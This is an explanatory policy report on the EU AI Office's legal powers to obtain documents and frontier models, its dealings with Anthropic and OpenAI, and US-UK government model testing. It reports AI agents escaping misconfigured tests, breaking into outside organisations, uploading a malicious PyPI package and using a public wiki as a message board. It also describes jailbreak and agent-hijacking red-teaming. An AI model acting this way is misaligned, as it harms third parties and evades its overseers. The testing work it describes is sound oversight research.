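| Framework | Automatically, within five business days of the company's approval | Code |
| Model Report | Automatically, by release or up to 15 business days later | Code |
| Serious incident reports | Automatically | Article 55; fixed deadlines in the Code |
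| Technical documentation | On request | Article 53 |
| Detailed architecture, evaluations and safeguards | On request | Code |
| Further samples from tests | On request | Code |
| Access to the model | On request, for a formal evaluation | Article 92 |

The drafters knew the Office would need people to read all this. They wanted 100 staff in its safety unit alone, more than twice the unit's present size, and 200 for the Act as a whole. They cited AISI's recruiting, which uses in-house head-hunters, as the example to follow.

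### Outside evaluators

Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release. The evaluators should get enough access to test the model properly, including, where appropriate, access to its written reasoning, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days suitable for most such tests.

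These terms are close to what a body like AISI would want. But the company chooses the evaluators, and the terms don't give the AI Office itself a model to test. Evaluators must have relevant expertise, secure systems and no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A foreign government's institute could presumably qualify, but that wouldn't settle how the Office may use its findings.

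A company can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is no more capable or risky than one already assessed as safe, which will seldom be true at the frontier. The second is when the company looked early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With few qualified testers and many releases, companies might use the second exception quite often.

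After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the strongest version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot retaliate against them for their findings if they follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. AI Office staff could read what these evaluators publish, like anyone else.

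### Companies that did not sign

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter is the one that matters for evidence on frontier models, so the Office should get the same Framework and Model Reports from xAI as from the others.

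Meta is not on the list. It had announced before the first signatures that it would not sign, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. None of the big Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, is on the list either.

Companies that don't sign the Code must still meet all the obligations in Articles 52, 53 and 55. They must also show the Commission that they comply by some other adequate means, but the Act prescribes no form or date for doing so. A non-signatory doesn't have to deliver a Model Report on release day, and the Code doesn't oblige it to bring in outside testers. It must report a serious incident "without undue delay", while a signatory may face a two-day deadline. The Office can ask a non-signatory for equivalent information, but it must work out what to ask for.

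In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission said it would focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and promised them less paperwork and more predictability. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### What the Commission can demand since August 2026

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025. The enforcement powers and fines followed on 2 August 2026, under the timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The law often refers to the Commission where readers might expect the AI Office, but it treats the two names as equivalent.

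The Commission's mildest power is to request information. It can ask a developer for the documents drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. Before making a request, the Office may invite the developer to a "structured dialogue", in effect an official conversation about the same questions. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons.

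Article 92 also lets the Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can do this to check whether a developer complies, but only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. This second ground does not require a failed request for documents, so a credible warning about a dangerous model could lead directly to an evaluation.

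Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and other technical means, "including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. The Commission can ask for:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
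- the means to inspect and change the system's state while working with it
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees

The AI Office can also require the company to switch off logging so that it can't see what the evaluators try. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the company must not impose technical limits that would undermine it. On paper, companies must give the AI Office much more access than they have to give AISI.

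The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it doesn't need all the skills in-house. It can take them directly from the scientific panel or recruit them through an open call. It has to consider any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible but may be awkward, because people who have tested frontier models have often done so while working with the companies that build them.

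Getting access to a model under Article 92 will take time. The Office may first spend weeks on a request for documents. A decision demanding access must then specify the technical means and a deadline, which the company can ask to extend if it gives reasons. The procedure is therefore better suited to investigating a model already in use than to a quick check in the month before launch.

If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer under Article 93 to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

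The Implementing Regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the Commission must find on initial examination that the developer has broken the Act. A dangerous model whose developer had complied with the Act would not meet the second condition.

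Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €40 billion, the ceiling would be €1.2 billion. Refusing to provide information or access is itself a ground for a fine, so a company gains little by hiding a model to conceal another violation. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Commission has five years from the conduct to act, or longer if it takes steps in the meantime.

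### Models that are not yet on the market

Article 2 excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping.

News coverage has sometimes suggested otherwise. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported the day after the powers took effect that the Commission could evaluate models before release. This reading has some support. Developers have to notify the Commission during training, Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, and signatories of the Code promise to assess risk throughout a model's life. The Commission can also order a model kept off the market.

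But these provisions concern what developers must do before release, and the Commission can check afterwards whether they did it. They don't necessarily allow its staff to examine a model that a company is still testing. An interim measure could stop a launch if, say, the developer had never notified the Commission, but that is different from examining the model. The exclusion in Article 2 is explicit, so a company would have a good argument for refusing access before release. The Office would have a much stronger case for access once the model was on sale. It could then reasonably ask for versions with few or no safeguards as well, because the Code treats them as versions of the same model.

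A lot therefore depends on when a model counts as being on the market. Under the Act, this happens when a company first supplies it in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. Supplying it through a restricted programme can be enough. Anthropic probably placed Mythos Preview on the EU market if it gave the model to a company for use in Europe, but probably not if only Americans used it in America. Developers can delay the Office's scrutiny of a model by starting with customers outside the EU.

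A developer that builds a model into its own system for purely internal work can sometimes avoid the Act, but this exception does not extend to systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Act therefore applies to a company using such a system internally in Paris or Dublin. It probably does not apply to a laboratory that uses an unreleased model only in California, although that may be the model a government would most like to know about.

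### What a developer can withhold on national security grounds

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it leaves national security to the member states. This exclusion is fairly narrow, since a model that a company sells to both the public and a defence ministry remains subject to the Act. The AI Office can still study whether a commercial model helps people attack power stations or make nerve agents, because the Act counts threats to public security among its systemic risks. But the Office has no authority over how an army uses the same model.

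Under the Code, signatories send the AI Office their Model Report without redactions unless "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require them. Neither a company's own view that a finding is too sensitive for Brussels nor a government's wish to withhold it would be enough. If the White House's September request to keep models from AISI was not legally binding, it would not have given OpenAI the right under the Code to redact any of its report to the AI Office.

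Classified results are different, because American law restricts who may see them. If CAISI found in a classified test that a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer could probably remove the finding from its Model Report. The Code partly addresses this problem by listing substitute tests for classified material among its examples of evaluation methods. These tests measure a similar skill without including the secret itself, so a company can report the score.

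The exception does not cover every document. Signatories must give the Office an unredacted Framework, a requirement that does not mention national security laws, and they may redact incident reports only as far as other EU law requires. Articles 91 and 92 contain no exception for foreign secrecy laws either. The Commission could therefore demand a passage that an American company had removed, though Article 78 would require the Commission to keep it confidential. The company might then have to choose between a European fine and an American prosecution. It would probably risk the fine, so the Commission might prefer not to demand the passage.

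A developer attaches outside evaluators' reports to the Model Report only if they are available, and only as far as existing confidentiality agreements permit. If AISI or CAISI gave the company its findings in confidence, the company could omit the whole report without having to invoke national security. It would still have to state whether outsiders, including governments, had influenced its decision to release the model. The AI Office could learn from this statement that a British or American test had affected a release, but not what the testers had found.

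## Whether the EU's legal powers have brought it access to models

The AI Office has been able to demand documents and models only since August 2026, so there is little experience by which to judge its powers. The longest dispute over access, about Anthropic's Mythos models, began in April and ended in September, five weeks after the powers took effect. Since then the Commission has mostly used the powers to ask questions, particularly about AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' systems.

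### Five months of asking for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI published its test results the following Monday. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The harder test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

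The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI had also told it to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can handle such equipment. Despite these limits, the British government knew within a week of the announcement roughly what sort of network was in danger.

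In May, the UK's AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI had by then tested two versions of the model, and no EU body had been able to try it.

Germany's BSI had only held talks with Anthropic. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic hadn't released the model on the market, The Decoder reports. The Commission said it was still examining how EU law applied.

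Pressure on Anthropic grew in May, when thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to Henna Virkkunen that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools and called for ENISA to get access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. At the hearing, on 6 May, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed that her talks with Anthropic had not led to access, but said that the Office's analysis of Mythos had found significant capabilities. The Office must therefore have based that analysis on something other than its own tests. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, did not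 share the alarm at the hearing and pointed out that companies were already patching their own flaws with the help of weaker models.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 May that the Commission had tried for weeks to get access to the model and had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. Schaefer reports that Washington opposed wider access at the time. Anthropic may therefore not have been entirely free to agree.

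Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May to ask again for access. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, the company's access programme for selected organisations, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The agreement was only in principle, and the two sides had yet to settle the terms. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains. Techzine, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the two sides argued for months over what ENISA would be allowed to do. A US export directive, which shut off Mythos 5 worldwide for part of June, was another obstacle.

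On 10 September, five months after the first announcement, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it.

### OpenAI's quicker offers

In May, while the Commission was still asking for access to Mythos, OpenAI, unprompted, offered the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, another model that can find and exploit security flaws. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to make the offer, which included briefings from the company's engineers. OpenAI also began contacting member states. Osborne said that AI laboratories should not be "the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

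Schaefer wrote that OpenAI was sharing the model with the AI Office, while LaCasse, relying on POLITICO, described talks about access. If Schaefer is right, the AI Office itself got access to a restricted frontier model in May, without any legal power to demand it. Neither writer said whether the office's staff ran any tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week. The contrast with Anthropic is striking but a little unfair, because OpenAI had already released Astra and so gave up less by letting ENISA in than Anthropic did with a model it had never generally released. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look helpful while Anthropic was in trouble with Brussels. The EU still got Astra later than Britain, whose AISI had tested it before release.

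### What ENISA was given

| | AISI: Mythos Preview | ENISA: Mythos 5 | ENISA: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Results about a week after the announcement | About three months after selected partners got it | Within about a week of release |
| On general release? | No | No | Yes |
| Version | Preview, then a newer version in May | Mythos 5, but not the newer 5.1 | Not specified further |
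| Safeguards on the tested version | Not stated | Not disclosed | Not reported |
| Known limits on use | None stated | Defensive use only | None reported |
| Basis | Voluntary | Agreement with Anthropic | Apparently voluntary |

Abdullahi (2026) notes in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* that ENISA's access gives the EU a way to check a developer's statements about a model. But the access belongs to ENISA, not the AI Office. The terms of ENISA's agreement with Anthropic are not public and may restrict what ENISA can pass on.

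ENISA is limited to defensive use of Mythos 5, which presumably lets it look for vulnerabilities in European software. If that limit rules out simulated attacks like AISI's, ENISA cannot measure how dangerous the model would be to a badly defended network. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA received, so it is also unclear whether its version refuses some requests.

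ENISA got access to Mythos 5 before any general release, which is better than the AI Act guarantees. But the access still came late. Selected partners had been using the model since June, so they could have found in the summer any flaw that ENISA found in September. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA still had no access to version 5.1.

The public record doesn't support The Next Web's presentation of the arrangement as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes Regnier as saying that ENISA "has been granted access" after "constructive engagement with Anthropic", which is how officials describe an agreement. Nobody has reported a Commission decision under Article 92, and the negotiations began in May, when the Commission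 could not have issued one.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent developers formal requests under Article 91. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. The Office asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Before the requests, Mätzler had found the Office's supervision very cooperative.

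Virkkunen described the subjects of the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how they protect the buildings and computers that house it. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A separate set of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Coverage of the requests often cites that figure, but it doesn't show how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

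She would not name the recipients. She said that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but not all, because the Office had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in mid-September the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. It cites an Agence Europe report that the requests went mainly to companies without informal contact with the Office. So the Office first used its legal power where it lacked voluntary contact, and companies that talked to it freely may have avoided a formal request.

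A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. It can also be fined for a false or incomplete answer, so it has reason to take more care than it might in a voluntary briefing.

By then the Office was also receiving incident reports. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed a report about this, but Regnier declined to say when it had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires reports without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with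 particular incidents.

### Two break-ins during testing

OpenAI and Anthropic received the formal questions because of two incidents in the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. In the other incident, one of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In September Anthropic reported in a further assessment that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anthropic published the assessment the day before the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5.

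Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen confirmed in Dublin on 14 October that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the companies.

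A Commission spokesperson later gave more detail in a Rapporteur article, relayed by *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as OpenAI had disclosed about Astra. These questions are better than a general request for documentation because they ask for facts that the companies hold and outsiders can't easily reconstruct, such as how many incidents never became public.

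The European Commission says the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control and becoming harder to monitor. A formal alert from the panel could lead directly to an evaluation under Article 92.

### Does the Act reach a model that is still being tested?

Lawyers who doubt that the Act covers the break-ins point first to Article 2, which excludes testing before release, because both incidents happened during tests. On this reading, the Commission can regulate the model that a company eventually sells, but not a failed test before release, however much damage it does. Hugging Face could still sue, and the police could still investigate.

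The opposing argument comes mostly from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports their view that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is compatible with what Virkkunen said in July, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, that the Act requires companies to evaluate advanced models and assess the safeguards carefully before placing the models on the EU market.

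The two positions are closer than they look. The Commission could argue that a company must properly assess a model's risks before selling it, and that an escape during testing is evidence that the company did not. It would not have to claim authority over the test itself, because the violation would begin when the model went on sale. This argument seems fairly strong if the company released the model without fixing what had gone wrong. It would be much weaker if the company had found and dealt with the cause before release, and it would fail if the model never reached the EU market.

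Article 2 exempts only activity before a model's release, but developers keep testing their models afterwards. The exclusion would not help a company if the model that escaped was already on sale in the EU at the time. The Commission therefore needs to know which model and version was running in each test.

The Commission could make two other arguments, though neither is very convincing. EU guidelines treat some internal use of a model as placing it on the market, for example if it affects the rights of people in the Union. An agent that broke into a European organisation might meet that description, which could be one reason the Commission asked where the EU had been affected. But the guidelines probably refer to deliberate use. The Commission could also argue that the agents were tested in real-world conditions because they hacked a company, and the Act's exclusion does not cover such tests.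 However, the developers had meant to keep their agents in a closed environment.

The July disclosures came before the Commission could impose fines, so the companies could also argue that it would be unfair to fine them for earlier conduct. That argument would not protect them if they continued to neglect the same duties afterwards.

The dispute affects the Office's power to impose penalties more than its power to ask questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so the Office can ask how they assess risk, whatever it concludes about the summer's tests. If the sceptics are right, it could learn a lot about the break-ins but be unable to impose penalties for them.

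As far as the public record shows, by early December both companies had answered the Commission's requests for information, and the Commission had neither fined them nor evaluated their models under Article 92. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

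### Who does the work

The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web. In June Virkkunen had said that the safety unit alone had more than 40 people, Pisonero Hernández reported. The lower number may leave out vacancies or support staff, or count only those assigned to enforcement. By October the team had to read Model Reports, assess answers on safety, follow up incident reports and prepare two possible cases against companies with large legal departments. Either number is small for that much work. The copyright requests add to it, although other staff may handle them.

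In April, officials inside the Office told POLITICO that it was understaffed and lacked the standing within the EU hierarchy to respond to a major crisis, according to LaCasse. Filling every post would not solve the second problem.

The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, filling a post that was empty during its earlier hiring troubles. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could disclose incidents that a company left out of its reports. In July Virkkunen announced a call to build up the EU's capacity to evaluate models, especially in cybersecurity, by 2027. If the Commission decided this winter to examine a model under Article 92, it would therefore probably have to rely on outside experts for much of the work.

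In November, three organisations that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs people who can verify, for example, how much computing power a company used or what its evaluations found. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter is advocacy, but it is right about the limits of information requests. OpenAI's answer to one may be complete and honest, but the Office would still have trouble telling it from an incomplete or dishonest one.

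### Did the coming powers help to get Mythos?

The Commission has not said whether political or legal pressure led to Anthropic's offer, but the approaching deadline may have helped. In May, Regnier said publicly that the Commission would make sure it received access after August if it needed it, and Sioli reminded Parliament that Anthropic would then come under her Office's jurisdiction. Anthropic made its offer about three weeks later. A company expecting a legal demand in two months may well prefer to negotiate terms first, particularly if it can choose to give access to a cybersecurity agency instead of its regulator.

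But Anthropic was also under other pressures, any of which could have been enough. The Next Web reported on 1 June that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states had all demanded access because Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on. OpenAI's offer had also made Anthropic look uncooperative.

Events after June don't suggest that the company was in a hurry to satisfy the regulator. The talks ran past 2 August without a deal, and the access eventually granted was for defensive use and excluded the newest version. The export directive explains some of the delay, but Washington lifted it on 30 June, and ENISA waited another ten weeks. The same law applied to OpenAI, which gave ENISA its model within about a week. The difference between the two companies must have come from their own policies, the kind of model involved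 and their relations with Washington. The law may have pushed both companies to give access, but it did not determine how soon or on what terms.

The EU's legal powers have done more for its access to information than for its access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the break-ins, and when the Office wanted more, it could require them to answer. AISI has no such power over either company. The EU's relations with both companies were reasonably good at the time, so it is still unclear what would happen if one refused outright.

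All the EU's access to models so far has come through voluntary arrangements, and it came later than Britain's. The EU's legal powers only came into force in August, so the delay before then was not a failure of those powers. Since then the Commission has had a clear opportunity to ask for more than ENISA's agreement allows, at least for models on the EU market such as Astra. It could request the version with the fewest safeguards for its own evaluators, but it had not publicly done so by early December. It may be waiting for the companies' answers, which the law encourages it to obtain first, or for enough staff to use the access.

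## How the United States and the United Kingdom test models together

The UK's AISI has tested American models before release since 2024. It has no legal right to access them, so it relies on agreements with the companies and on a partnership with its American counterpart. Both bodies were called the AI Safety Institute when the partnership began, and the American one was renamed CAISI a year later. The two institutes mostly run their own tests and compare results.

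### The agreement of April 2024

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a summary of the memorandum, the institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and procedures
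- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model
- do technical research together
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information about all their activities, as far as national laws and contracts allow

The last item is limited because AISI gets models under agreements with developers, and if one of those agreements keeps the results confidential, AISI can't pass them on to CAISI. The summary also contains no promise that either institute would get access to models the other had. The only test it mentions was to be of a publicly available model. The US Department of Commerce described a closer partnership, announcing that the institutes would "work seamlessly" and exchange expert staff. In the British summary, they would only explore staff exchanges.

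Both institutes depended on the companies for access to unreleased models. AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared its results with the American institute. In August, the American institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Tech Monitor reported that it planned to work with AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. From then on, both institutes could ask for the same model at the same time.

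Between October and November 2024, the US and UK institutes also worked with Singapore's institute to test a public model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three standard benchmarks, including one that covers 14 languages. Their specialists met every week to coordinate. The institutes wanted to learn how to run a test jointly. According to NIST, they knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. This may be the exercise that the memorandum had promised.

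### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institutes have published the results of two joint tests of models they received before release. The first was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and the second was of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both times, the institutes had the model for a limited period and gave the developer their findings before the release. They published the Sonnet results four weeks after the model's release and the o1 results about two weeks after.

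NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the tests as "separate but complementary". For hacking, the American institute used 40 public challenges from competitions, while AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which were developed privately. Private challenges are less likely to be in a model's training data, so the British set was probably the better test of whether a model could solve new problems. The institutes divided the o1 test in the same way, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each figure in brackets below is the score of the best other model in that test.

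| Test | Run by | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| Biology research questions | US | Similar to other models | Similar to other models |
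| Resistance to jailbreaks | Both | Both institutes got round the safeguards | Not tested |

In the American test, o1 was the best hacker of the models tested. It solved 18 of the 40 challenges, four more than the next best, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. In the British test it did no better than the best other model, and possibly worse, since NIST's summary gives its apprentice-level score as 36 percent and the full technical report gives 46. Sonnet came out slightly ahead in the British test and one challenge behind in the American one. NIST warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other. They are still a good reason to have two sets of tests and to be careful with a summary of only one.

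Only the American institute published its biology findings. AISI tested both models but said it was not publishing its findings "at this time". The American institute found that Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on most of the multiple-choice questions. With access to bioinformatics tools, the model did better and sometimes beat the experts. It is unclear whether the American institute saw AISI's unpublished results.

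According to the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), much of the work went into getting a fair result. Staff first ran the model on a small set of tasks and read its attempts to find faults in the test setup. They then adjusted the prompts, ran the full set of tests, fixed the remaining problems as far as they could and ran everything again. OpenAI had given them an early version that struggled to use tools and format its answers, so they added simple mechanisms to help it recover from errors. That version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one.

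o1 had ten attempts at each of the American hacking challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. It solved 45 percent of the challenges this way, compared with a 35 percent success rate on a single attempt. The institutes spent much less on these attempts than it would cost to pay people to do the tasks, so a determined attacker with a larger budget could probably have got better results from the model.

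The American team ran its hacking challenges with Inspect, AISI's testing software, which is evidence that the two institutes shared methods. They also worked together to interpret the findings, but each ran its tests independently and reported its results in its own chapters.

Specialists from two American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, read records of o1's hacking attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the model might manage in practice. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. NIST mentions no British agency in a similar role.

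### From safety to security

AISI was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its account of the Sonnet test (AI Security Institute, 2024). Britain had recently declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said both decisions had drawn much attention because Britain had led the international effort on AI safety since 2023.

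The American institute became CAISI in June. An August 2025 update to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) says its mission expanded beyond safety to include American leadership in standards, national security and innovation. CAISI continued to work on cyber and biological risks. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, it also kept its early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

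The American institute probably changed more than the British one when the two were renamed. Both already worked on security, since their 2024 tests concentrated on hacking, biology and AI development. AISI still studies whether people can keep control of advanced models, which was a central safety question before the change. CAISI now also has to promote American industry, including against foreign regulation, and its agreements with developers are now also meant to inform the government about international competition in AI.

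### Separate projects with the same companies

The accounts OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025 include no further joint tests like those of 2024. The two companies had been working with both institutes, but on different problems.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and uses a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take over the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they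 had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

AISI had meanwhile been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May, including those of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
- internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger

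OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts and disabled some safeguards so AISI could examine the others one at a time. The two teams met about once a week. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that bypass the safeguards for almost any harmful question. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tried again. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

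This access was much closer than the access the institutes describe in their 2024 reports, and the results changed products that millions of people use. The account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that the collaboration worked, though it is open about the flaws. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also reports that both institutes had access to its systems at various stages of development.

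Dividing the work made sense for two institutes with limited staff, but it meant that neither checked the other's findings, at least in OpenAI's account. A third government would have had to ask CAISI about hijacking ChatGPT Agent and AISI about the biological safeguards to learn about both.

### CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms, which let CAISI test the companies' models before and after release and do research with them. The commerce secretary has also made CAISI the industry's main US government contact for testing commercial AI systems.

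Experts from other parts of the government can join the evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. NSA staff had already helped with o1 in 2024, but the taskforce gives agencies a regular way to contribute. CAISI needs this help because it is small and can hardly employ its own specialists in every kind of weapon. A developer that lends CAISI a model may therefore be showing it to several agencies.

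CAISI often receives model versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions are the most dangerous if stolen or leaked, which is one reason to test them in a secure location.

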